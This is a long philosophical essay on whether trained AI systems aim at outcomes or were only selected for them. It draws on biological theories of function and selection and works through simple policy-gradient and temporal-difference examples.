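# Selected for an outcome or aiming at it: explaining what trained AI systems do

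## The inference from "it was reinforced" to "it aims at this"

Most current artificial intelligence systems get their behavior from training. Engineers set up a network of simple mathematical units with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program changes the weights over many rounds until the network's outputs score well on some measure. People often describe the result in terms of purpose, saying that a chess program wants to win or that a chatbot tries to please. Some say more generally that a system trained on a score aims at a high score.

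Philosophers of biology have debated for decades a question similar to whether a system's training history supports the claim that it aims at an outcome. Natural selection also shapes things by their effects, and observers are also tempted to say what the results are for. These philosophers had to separate three claims that people often treat as one in ordinary speech: that an effect explains why a trait exists, that the trait has a function, and that the organism pursues a goal. Their distinctions apply fairly well to trained systems, with some adjustments.

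Whether a system aims at an outcome or was only selected for it affects what the system will do in situations its training never contained. If the usual way of getting a high score stopped working, a system that aims at a high score would look for another way, while a system with habits that used to score well would probably keep following them.

### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The network receives a new input and produces an output, a program scores the output, and an update rule shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score.

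In much of machine learning, the number is a loss, which training adjusts the system to reduce. In the first phase of its training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word that actually came next, so the loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights.

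Reinforcement learning works without a correct answer on file. The system acts, and the scoring program returns a reward, a number that the update rule uses to make that behavior more or less likely. Researchers call the system's mapping from situations to actions its policy. The simplest rule for training one is the basic policy-gradient rule, also known as REINFORCE:

Δθ = η · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

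Here θ stands for the weights, πθ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, R for the reward that followed, and η for a small step size. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable. The rule moves them in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. A reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the action less probable. Practical versions usually subtract an average reward from R, so that actions with below-average rewards become less probable.

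In a toy example, a policy chooses between two levers. Pressing the right lever earns a reward of 1 and pressing the left earns 0. During training, a lamp is always lit above the right lever. The policy has two weights: *a* adds to the score of whichever lever is on the right, and *b* adds to the score of whichever lever is lit. The probability of pressing right is then 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)), which is 0.5 when both weights start at zero. If the policy happens to press right, the gradient for each weight is one minus the probability of pressing right, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, both weights rise to 0.5 and the probability of pressing right rises to about 0.73. A second rewarded press raises it to about 0.82.

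In this case, the reward only multiplies the weight change. The policy's only inputs are the positions of the levers and the lamp. Designers can also feed in past rewards, but the rule does not require it. The two weights grow by equal amounts, although the lamp does not affect the payout. If the lamp moves to the left lever after training, the two levers have equal scores, and the policy presses the wrong one half the time, however long it trained.

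### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave biologists a vocabulary for this kind of situation in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, using a toy as an illustration. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes that are widest at the top and narrowest at the base. Balls of different sizes and colors start at the top. After a good shake, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects for small size, because size is what let those balls through. There is selection of green balls, since they ended up at the bottom, but no selection for greenness. In an essay from the same year, quoted in the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017), Sober makes the smallest balls black, but the change doesn't matter because color doesn't affect which balls fall through.

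In the formal definition, as Sober (2010) restates it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines selection of a trait without mentioning causation. It requires only that individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it.

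Hearts are the standard biological example. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. In a population where only some animals have hearts, those animals have both traits and the rest have neither, so the traits must spread together. But only the pumping kept the animals alive. Sober points out that an experimenter could in principle check this by muffling the sound while the heart still pumps, or by stopping the pumping while the sound continues, and seeing how the animals fare. Geneticists do something similar when they knock out one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both.

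Jerry Fodor doubted that natural selection, a process with no mind, could favor one of two coextensive traits over the other. But he accepted that the toy sorts for shape. In his retelling, round red marbles fall through round holes, and the device's structure determines that it selects them for being round. Sober replied that nature contains mechanisms too, and asked why they should not determine what is selected for in the same way. That reply seems right. Even if it is wrong, training resembles the toy, because the scoring program is a mechanism that someone built and can usually inspect.

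However, inspection can't fully settle what training selected for. In the lever box, the scoring program checks the side and ignores the lamp, so among *presses* there was selection for being on the right and only selection of being lit. But inside the policy, a *leaning* toward lit levers produced presses on the right, and so earned reward, just as surely as a leaning toward the right did. Sober defines selection for a property by what caused success in the particular population, so among leanings, training in that box selected for both. A claim about what training selected for therefore has to specify whether it is about actions, dispositions or whole networks.

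It is also unclear whether training a single network counts as selection. Shaking the toy sorts the balls without changing them. Luque connects this with another of Sober's examples, a class that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not how Sam or Marisa learned to read. Their lessons and parents explain that. A gradient update looks more like the lessons, since it changes the network rather than selecting it from a group.

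Luque argues that the filter picture is too narrow even for biology. He describes a simulation in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red, though no balls have been removed. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Teleological Explanations and Selective Mechanisms*, go further and drop the requirement of copying. They define selection as differential reinforcement, where reinforcing something may mean reproducing, preserving, promoting or intensifying it. They count trial-and-error learning as selection because the results of behaviors determine which ones the learner comes to repeat. The policy-gradient rule easily fits this definition. But so do a shopper choosing apples and insulin regulating blood sugar, so classifying training as selection in this sense tells us little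 about what the trained system is like.

### Two senses of "function"

The step from selection to function has its own literature. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, an article that Larry Wright published in 1973 decisively re-oriented the debate. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

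Pumping meets both conditions, since hearts exist because they pump, and pumping is a result of having them. Thumping meets only the second, since hearts thump but don't exist because they do. Earlier hearts pumped, and their owners survived and had offspring, so there are hearts now. The first condition therefore doesn't require an effect to produce its own cause, though it can look that way. Pumping is an etiological function, which is an effect that explains historically why a trait exists or persists.

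Wright's conditions are too permissive. González de Prado and Saborido cite a counterexample from Mark Bedau, in which a stick in a river creates a backwash that keeps it pinned against a rock. The stick is there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there, but nobody would say that the stick creates the backwash in order to stay put. Later selected-effects theories exclude the case by requiring that the effect explain the thing's presence through a process of selection.

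Robert Cummins rejected the historical approach in *Functional Analysis* (1975), complaining that philosophers had never systematically defended its assumptions. His main objection, quoted in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, is that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there, since a heart has to exist before it can pump anything. This is less damaging to Wright than it sounds, because what earlier hearts did can explain why later ones exist. Cummins also proposed a method that has lasted, in which we find a part's function by choosing a capacity of the whole system and working out what the part contributes to it. Craver, in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, calls these contributions role functions.

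A part's role function depends on which capacity one is explaining. The heart's role is to pump in an account of how blood circulates, but its thump also has a role in an account of how a clinic detects faulty valves. One can study a part's role function without knowing its history. If an engineer resets weight *b* in the lever policy to zero and sees the probability of a right press fall, the engineer has learned something about that weight's role function, even if all records of the training run are lost.

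Etiological and role accounts of function differ most clearly in how they treat failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage has left it unable to do so. An etiological account easily explains this, since the gland exists because its ancestors secreted melatonin. A role function is a capacity that the part has now, so the damaged gland has lost it. Defenders of role functions have replied that biology can do without a notion of malfunction, or that malfunction is only a statistical departure from what is typical. For trained networks, the choice of account determines whether we can say that a component is failing to perform its function in a new environment or only that it now does something else.

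### Aims

Here, a system aims at an outcome if its present workings track that outcome, so that its behavior changes when a different behavior would bring the outcome about. We can test for this by changing the situation so that the usual behavior no longer produces the outcome but another behavior the system is capable of would, and seeing whether the system switches.

Many things with functions fail it. Suppose a plant closes its flowers when the temperature drops, and this trait spread because it protects the pollen on cold nights. Protecting pollen is then the etiological function of the closing. If a cold rain falls during a warm spell but lowers the temperature too little to trigger the response, the flowers stay open and the pollen spoils. Nothing in the plant tracks the state of its pollen. It only responds to temperature, which was enough to protect the pollen in the past.

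The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses a plant that closes its flowers to illustrate a related requirement, robustness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that closing in response to temperature alone is not a robust outcome, while closing in response to either temperature or light is minimally robust. Shea's requirement concerns different inputs that lead to the same result. A plant with two triggers for one fixed response would still not be aiming at safe pollen, because it has no other behavior to switch to when closing would fail.

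A thermostat is a harder case. Its designers gave it the function of keeping a room comfortable, which it does by switching the heating on and off. But if a reading lamp warms the sensor, the heating stays off while the room grows cold. If the thermostat aims at anything, it aims at a certain temperature at the sensor, which is not quite its function. So a system can have an aim that differs from its function, or a function and no aim.

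The lever policy on its own fails the test for reward. If the box is rewired after training so that the left lever gives the reward, with the lamp left where it is and the weights frozen, the policy keeps pressing right. If the training loop is still running, an occasional press on the left earns a reward, the rule pushes both weights down, and after enough presses the policy favors the left. The policy together with its updates therefore passes the test. People who disagree about a system's aims often don't say whether they mean the policy alone or the policy with its updates.

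### Three gaps

The inference from a training record to an aim can now be set out as a chain of four claims:

1. This behavior earned reward or lowered the loss, and training made it more likely.
2. Training selected for the property of bringing about a certain outcome.
3. Bringing about that outcome is the function of whatever in the system produces it.
4. The system aims at that outcome.

Only the opening claim is a matter of record. Each of the others says more than the one before it.

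The reward record alone doesn't show which property was selected for, because other properties came along with it. Some were present in exactly the same cases as the one that mattered, like the lamp. Others were side effects. Biologists speak of pleiotropy when one gene has two effects on an organism, so that selection for a useful effect can spread a useless or harmful one. Something similar happens in networks. Many behaviors depend on the same weights, so an update that strengthens a rewarded response can alter responses that the scoring program never evaluated. An engineer can narrow down which property was selected for by changing one property at a time and training again, much as geneticists do with knockouts, but only among properties that someone thought to vary.

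Even if that problem were solved, selection for a property may not pick out a single function, because effects come in chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Karen Neander about antelopes with an altered form of hemoglobin. The change increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Every link helped to spread the trait, so any of them could be called its function. The same happens in training. A chatbot's accurate answer satisfies a grader, the grader's approval becomes a high reward, and the reward makes such answers more likely. From the same training record, one person could conclude that the network's function is to inform people, another that it is to win approval, and a third that it is to get reward.

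The remaining step is from function to aim, and intuitions differ most about this one. González de Prado and Saborido observe that when a person chooses an action for its consequences, a selected-effects theory counts those consequences as the action's goal. That is plausible for deliberate choice, where the same person selects and acts, but less plausible when something else did the selecting. In their own example, manufacturers give hammers a compact head with a flat face because that shape drives nails. Driving nails is therefore what hammers are for, but no hammer aims at anything. A trained network is like the hammer in that an outside process selected its dispositions, but those dispositions may include ways of comparing actions by their consequences, as a person does. We cannot tell whether they do from the history of selection alone.

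Four views of trained systems differ on which of the gaps between reinforcement and aim can be closed. One holds that training gives functions to the parts of a network much as natural selection gives them to organs. This supports an inference from reinforcement to function but leaves open what, if anything, the system aims at. Another holds that learning from reward gives the whole system a goal, so for systems that learn this way, the full inference from reinforcement to aim works. A third holds that aims depend entirely on a system's present workings. Its defenders compare trained systems to organisms as "adaptation-executers", which carry out what worked for their ancestors and need not pursue what it achieved. They therefore treat history as at best a clue to where an aim might be found. The fourth holds that an aim is whatever goal best predicts what the system does, so someone who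 accepts it can skip the inference from reinforcement and go straight to the predictions.

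## First view: training history gives a network's parts their functions

The view that training gives a network's parts their functions relies on a theory that philosophers developed to explain the functions of organs. The view works only if the theory can cover networks without also attributing functions to things that obviously have none.

### From leaking hoses to learning

Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample in 1976, which Butlin (2022) retells in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. A gas hose springs a leak, and the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, so the leak persists. Like the stick pinned against a rock, the leak meets both of Wright's conditions, but nobody would call releasing gas its function.

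Networks can contain something similar. Many use units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If that sum is negative for every training example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training tends to leave the unit unchanged. The unit's silence therefore explains why it stays silent, but avoiding updates is not its function, so a theory of functions for networks has to exclude this case.

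Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander repaired Wright's account in the 1980s by tying functions to natural selection, as García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) explain in their critical survey, *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. For Millikan, a part has a function only if what earlier parts of the same type did helped keep that type in the population. The leak therefore has no function, because it does not descend from earlier leaks that poisoned repairers. Unfortunately, this condition also rules out functions for the parts of a single trained network, since they have no ancestors either.

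Inheritance alone would not be enough to give a part a function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon point out that offspring inherit the heart's red color, like its thump, along with its ability to pump. Stronger versions of the theory exclude such traits by requiring selection for the effect. The theory needs the same restriction when applied to networks, because a weight can survive training without having helped reduce the loss.

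Other philosophers limited the relevant history to the more recent past. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is the effect that explains its recent maintenance under selection. Paul Griffiths suggested looking back just far enough that the trait would have begun to degenerate if it had been useless. On both accounts, flight is no longer a function of ostrich wings, although it explains why the ostrich's distant ancestors had wings.

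Justin Garson dropped the requirement of reproduction and allowed functions to come from differential retention, in which some things last longer than others because of what they do. For example, a developing brain grows more synapses than it will keep. Those that tend to fire together survive, and the others disappear. Synapses don't reproduce, but on Garson's account the surviving ones can have functions because their effects explain why they survived.

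If persistence can give a part its function, however, a leak in a hose may again count as having one. Suppose a building has twenty leaking hoses, and repairers fix all but the two whose gas drives them away. Those two leaks have outlasted the others because of their effects. A defender of Garson can reply that synapses compete with one another and leaks do not. This reply excludes the leaks, but it makes functions depend on competition, which is awkward for a network trained alone.

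Nicholas Shea offers a different repair. According to Butlin, he names several processes that can stabilize a feature, or make it persist because of its effects, rather than looking for one restrictive definition of function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists them as natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual organism or system, and learning from feedback. Butlin says that Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it produces complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly, especially by using representations. A leak cannot do this. Since learning is on the list in its own right, a network can acquire functions on Shea's account whether or not its training resembles evolution.

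### Training as a source of functions

Butlin argues that learning resembles natural selection because in both, things persist when they have the right kind of effects. His example of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, illustrates the comparison's five parts. The entity with changeable features is the network, and those features are its weights. Its environment is the collection of training images, its inputs are the individual images, and its outputs are probabilities for each of 1,000 categories. The feedback comes from the training program, which supplies the correct label and uses it to adjust the weights. For an animal, the corresponding feedback is whether it survives and reproduces.

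After some training, a pattern of activity inside AlexNet might correlate with pictures of pandas and cause the network to give "panda" a high probability. Training tends to preserve the weights that connect the pattern to that output, and it does so because the pattern occurs when the picture shows a panda. We can therefore say that the pattern's function is to indicate pandas, and that something has gone wrong when a black-and-white dog sets it off.

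The view's main attraction is that it can identify mistakes. An engineer who knew only what currently activates the pattern could report that it responds to pandas and to some dogs, but that alone would not make the responses to dogs errors. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this difficulty to Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light produces the same state in an observer as a dog does, a theory of representation has to explain why the state represents dogs rather than dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. A history of selection or learning can explain this, because the state stayed in use due to its connection with dogs.

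### Whether gradient descent is selection

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats training as artificial selection. In their view, the function of an arrangement of weights is whatever it did to lower the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves weights toward lower loss, but they think the difference is irrelevant. They argue that both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

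Optimization alone does not seem to count as selection. An architect who calculates that a thicker beam will hold up a roof is optimizing, but the beam gets its function from the architect's intentions, without any selection. A selected-effects theory requires a thing's actual effects to explain why it is there, so it matters whether a weight changes before or after it has had any effects.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)². The slope of the loss is 2(*w* − 3). Starting from zero, with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to 0.6, then to 1.08, and gradually toward 3. The effects of a weight of 0.6 cannot explain the first move, because the network had not yet run with that weight. The slope at zero is negative, which means that a larger weight would lower the loss, and the move was calculated from that slope, so this looks so far more like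 design than selection.

But suppose that late in training something moves the weight from 3 to 3.5. The loss rises, the slope becomes 1, and the next update brings the weight back to 3.4. The weight stays near 3 because the loss is low there and training corrects any departure. The weight's effects therefore explain its maintenance much better than its arrival, and Godfrey-Smith's version of the theory is about maintenance.

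Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step. If they removed 1 percent per step (real settings are usually much gentler), a weight that made no difference to the loss would lose nearly two thirds of its size in 100 steps. With this shrinkage, a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

The lack of rivals is a more serious difficulty. Garson's examples begin with a surplus of variants, which is then reduced. The immune system, for instance, generates a huge variety of antibodies at random, removes those that bind to the body itself, and multiplies those that happen to bind to an invader. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network without ever producing the alternatives.

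Some competition does occur below the level of the whole network. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions, and these compete because their probabilities must add up to one, so making a rewarded action more likely makes the others less likely. Pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict the next word, involves no such trials, because the model does not have to act on its predictions.

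Parts of a network may also compete. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network first memorized particular sums, then gradually switched to a general method that maps the numbers onto a circle. This looks like one variant displacing another, but the task was artificial, and it is hard to say how often parts of a large language model compete like this.

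Developers also select among whole models when they train several versions, keep the best and copy it onto many machines. This is selection in the ordinary sense, but it involves far too few candidates to explain the detailed arrangement of parts inside the chosen model.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon object to selected-effects theories in general because they see natural selection as only a passive filter. They argue that organisms keep themselves alive and selection preserves traits that already benefit them, so selection cannot be what makes a trait functional. Gradient descent is not a passive filter, since its update rule produces the changes. But the benefit must still come first, because a weight must already be lowering the loss before training can maintain it for doing so. A selected-effects theorist can accept this, because the theory explains why a part persists, and an account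 of role functions can explain what the part contributes.

If functions require competing variants, reinforcement learning can give functions to tendencies to act, but it is doubtful that pre-training gives them to the parts of a language model. Shea's account covers both cases and seems the better choice. The leaks in the building with twenty hoses differed from one another, and some outlasted others, but none acquired a function. Since having competitors did not give any leak a function, it is hard to see why a weight should need competitors to have one.

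### What training stabilizes in a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of a part that might have a function comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers edited the activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

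The editing experiment shows what those internal states do now, which is their role function. To establish an etiological function, researchers would also have to show that training kept the states because they lowered the loss. They could disable the states at several points during training and measure how much the loss rose each time.

With ordinary text, it is less clear whether a part's function concerns the world or only words. Williams discusses a study in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models answer questions about capital cities by adding a particular list of numbers to their internal activity. Adding this list turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", and it often pushes the model from other countries toward their capitals too, although it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. The function of this operation might be to get from a country to its capital, or only from one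 word to another that tends to follow it.

Williams argues that the function of a model as a whole depends on how people trained it. Pre-training stabilizes a disposition to produce probable continuations. If the most common way to finish a sentence is false, pre-training does not penalize the model for producing it. Developers often then fine-tune the model. In one common form of fine-tuning, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Developers may ask the raters to judge how helpful, honest and harmless the answers are. Answers can then lose reward because they are false or incoherent, so Williams concludes that fine-tuned models can have the task of giving answers that fit the facts.

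He illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text and fails if its task is to name the capital.

The choice of task also affects how researchers should score experiments. Chen and colleagues altered the internal activity of two models so that it matched the real coordinates of cities less well, and the models got worse at saying which countries the cities were in. Williams notes that both models had only been pre-trained, so by his account the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less probable, not less true. He adds that they would also need to disturb the models' record of which words occur together, to see which change does more damage. The two tests could give different results, because "Australia"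 probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

Even a model that only predicts text could have parts that represent real geography. For example, it might imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the correct capitals and then introducing mistakes. A model's overall task therefore does not determine the functions of its parts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which Grindrod (2024) discusses in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. They hold that a state represents something in the world only if it has a suitable causal or informational link to that thing and belongs to a system whose history has given it a function involving the world. They think language models can meet the first condition through text, much as people today can think about Aristotle. They suggest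 that a model could meet the second through feedback about whether its answers are true, through worked examples in a prompt, or by learning the standards of a limited domain such as tic-tac-toe. The suggestion about prompts fits poorly with a theory based on stabilization, since a prompt does not change the weights and its influence normally ends with the conversation.

Grindrod agrees that pre-training does not supply a function involving the world. He argues that a model could learn to predict text in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing, and would probably do it well. This shows that predicting text does not require a world for the text to describe, though a model trained on text about real places might still use one. He also doubts that fine-tuning could supply such a function, because it is a relatively marginal procedure and models such as GPT-3 were already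 impressive without it.

If a part's function depends on its recent history, fine-tuning could give a new function to abilities that pre-training built. Similarly, fossils suggest that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped their descendants to fly. Natural selection then reshaped feathers for flight, which became one of their functions even though most of the structure was already in place. But fine-tuning would give new functions only to abilities that it reshaped, or that it would have weakened if raters had disliked the results. The functions of everything else would still come from pre-training.

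*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), challenges the claim that fine-tuning connects models to the facts. It argues that current language models have significant trouble meeting the selection-history requirement. It concludes that the internal features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these features toward human beliefs. It adds that a model may not need to represent the world to understand things about it.

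Williams's example supports the point about beliefs, since raters who have not heard about Kraków will reward "Warsaw" and mark down the true answer. If we change the fact but not the rater's belief, the reward stays the same. Shea's account of frogs has no intermediate step like the rater's belief. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted because those things were usually food. If the flies looked the same but were worthless as food, the frogs would go hungry.

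Truth still has some influence on fine-tuning, because raters can check facts, and over many ratings true answers will probably receive more reward than false ones. Whether the model's function is then to tell the truth or to match what raters believe is part of the wider problem of working out which property training selected for. Some training doesn't use raters. When a program runs a model's code and rewards the model for passing tests, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the output, though incorrect code can sometimes pass the tests.

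### Functions from designers and users

Networks are artifacts, and artifacts can get functions from the people who make and use them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that AI systems have "deployment functions", which are the things people design, deploy or use them to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only on next-word prediction.

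The parts of a network pose a problem for this proposal, because nobody designs them by hand. According to the abstract of *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the components of opaque networks do not get functions from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

The abstract's counterexample is ancient Roman concrete. It lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but forming the plates is still the minerals' function, because the Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea and the plates help it do so. In the same way, a network component has a deployment function if what it does contributes to the job people give the system, even if they don't know the component exists.

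According to the abstract, this account has two advantages. Unlike role functions, deployment functions are supposed to set a standard that a component can fail to meet. They also suit researchers who study the insides of networks, because those researchers mostly want to know how components affect the jobs people now use a system for.

The first advantage is less secure than the second. A component gets its deployment function by contributing to the system's job, so one that stops contributing seems to lose the function rather than fail at it. The abstract's answer is that a malfunctioning component fails to make its characteristic contribution. But something other than the component's present activity has to determine which contribution is characteristic. That could be what the component usually does or what it did in the past, but then the account would again depend on statistics or history.

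Deployment functions also leave out unwanted behavior. Suppose raters liked flattery, fine-tuning strengthened a component that makes answers more flattering, and a hospital now uses the model to answer medical questions. The component doesn't serve the hospital's purpose, so it has no deployment function there. Its function on the etiological account is to please raters, which explains why it exists and gives the hospital some idea of when to expect flattery. The etiological account is therefore more useful for anticipating unwanted behavior, while the deployment account is more useful for deciding what to fix. One component could have both kinds of function.

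### Functions without aims

Training may give functions to a network's parts, but something can have a function without being an agent. Butlin gives the example of a heart, which can perform its function well or badly. He says much the same of AlexNet, which performs the function of classifying images but does not pursue a goal.

A function that belongs to the whole network is not an aim either. Williams writes that purely pre-trained models have the "function or goal" of predicting the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), but a model can have the function without the goal. In his example, a year passes and everyone now writes that Poland's capital is Kraków, but the model's weights have not changed. Asked for the capital, it still answers "Warsaw". That is no longer the probable continuation, so the model now fails at its function. Like the plant whose flowers stay open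 in a cold rain, it has nothing in it that detects the failure or leads it to try something else.

If the prompt contained a news report about the move, the model might well answer "Kraków", and its present workings would then track something. But we would discover this by changing the prompt, not by finding out which loss its training had reduced.

Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment shows that functions and aims need not occur together. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts that the duplicate's internal states would have no settled content at first, but could acquire it as the duplicate learned from feedback. The equivalent for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly.

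On a historical account, the trained model's parts would have functions and the random file's would not, even though the two networks would give the same probabilities for every prompt and respond in the same way to every change in circumstances. If aims depend on present workings, the networks have the same aims or both have none. Anyone who infers an aim from training history would have to show that some kinds of learning do more than give functions to parts, as Butlin argues learning from reward does.

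## Second view: learning from reward gives the whole system a goal

Butlin asks what separates the simplest agents from non-agents, so he sets aside planning, emotion and reflection on one's own motives. He starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that only things that have learned can act. Butlin agrees but argues that only some kinds of learning produce agents.

### Dretske's three conditions

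For Dretske, an action is behavior that thought governs. In Butlin's restatement, an output of type B is an action when three conditions hold:

- Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
- The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
- It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at things as it explores. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. Red pellets taste good, and this reward strengthens the connection between that state and pecking, so the bird comes to eat red pellets selectively. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets, and even that a bird in that state believes red pellets are in front of it.

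The third condition is needed because a state can have a meaning and cause something without the meaning making any difference. If someone shouts "fire" on a mountain and the noise starts an avalanche, the word's meaning has nothing to do with the avalanche. The bird's visual state, however, causes pecking because of what it indicates. The connection between the state and pecking formed because the state occurred when there were red pellets to eat. If the state had occurred in front of gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward.

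Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to set up this arrangement, when evolution or a designer could do it. The easy answer is that plants and simple devices would then count as agents. Dretske discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color in midsummer, so something inside it must correlate with the season and cause the change. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying and adds that an agent should perhaps have some independence from what its designers knew, but he then grants Dretske the learning requirement without fully defending it. That leaves a gap in his argument, since his later verdicts depend heavily on history.

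Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Trained networks look like clear counterexamples to the second premise.

### Why AlexNet is not an agent

The image classifier AlexNet meets all three conditions. Training connected an internal pattern to the answer "panda" because the pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. Dretske's theory therefore implies that AlexNet is an agent, and Butlin takes this as a reason to amend the theory.

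A follower of Dretske could accept that AlexNet is a very simple agent. The objection rests partly on how odd that sounds, but also on how AlexNet was trained. It learned by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct output for each input. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next, so it can't do anything now that would make a later task easier.

In reinforcement learning, a system's action affects which situation it faces next, and the reward doesn't indicate which action would have been best. To do well, the system usually has to learn how to reach situations where high rewards are available, sometimes by giving up a smaller reward now. An action that helps it reach those situations has instrumental value.

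Butlin's amended account, which he calls the instrumental view, has two parts. First, at least some of an agent's outputs must depend on its inputs, and this dependence must come from a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that it uses information about how outputs lead to new inputs, and that its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over an episode of interaction, such as a whole game.

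On the instrumental view, a system has to learn to produce its outputs *because* they contribute to doing well over the episode. It isn't enough for the system to learn and also to behave instrumentally. A robot that engineers program to take an efficient route through one maze makes moves that help with later ones, but it has learned nothing.

### How credit reaches an action that earned nothing

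DQN, a system from 2015, reached human-level performance on Atari video games. It receives the pixels on the screen as input and the game score as reward. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. It improves these estimates using the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

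R is the reward just received. Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below one, that discounts that value. Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken. If the error is positive, the action turned out better than estimated, and the system raises the estimate.

Suppose a game has a ladder with a prize at the top, and walking to the foot of the ladder earns no points. The system's estimate for walking there is 4, and its estimate for the best action at the foot of the ladder is 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The system therefore raises its estimate for walking to the ladder, although the walk earned nothing.

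With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves from 4 to 4.5. If the value at the ladder stays at 10, repeated updates move the estimate toward 9. Suppose the system could instead collect 6 points at once and end the game. That option ranks higher at first, but the fifth update raises the estimate for walking just past 6, and from then on the system ranks walking to the ladder higher. This requires the system to try the walk occasionally while it still ranks lower, as such systems generally do in training. Credit can also spread to earlier actions, so an unrewarded action one step before the walk would eventually have an estimate of about 0.9 × 9, or 8.1.

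Haas's *Reinforcement learning* illustrates the difference between reward and expected value with a cup of coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because it leads to coffee. Haas explains the update with a borrowed example about forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90 percent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60 percent, a temporal-difference learner lowers Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday. In the mid-1990s, researchers found that temporal-difference learning closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals. This makes it less strange to compare DQN with an animal, although a shared learning rule doesn't show that both have goals.

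Butlin's argument that DQN has a goal depends on how we explain its moves. DQN walks to the ladder because similar walks contributed to higher scores over whole games. Such an explanation refers to a sequence of outputs and their effects on the environment, and the whole system produces that sequence. He therefore attributes the goal to the system and only functions to its parts.

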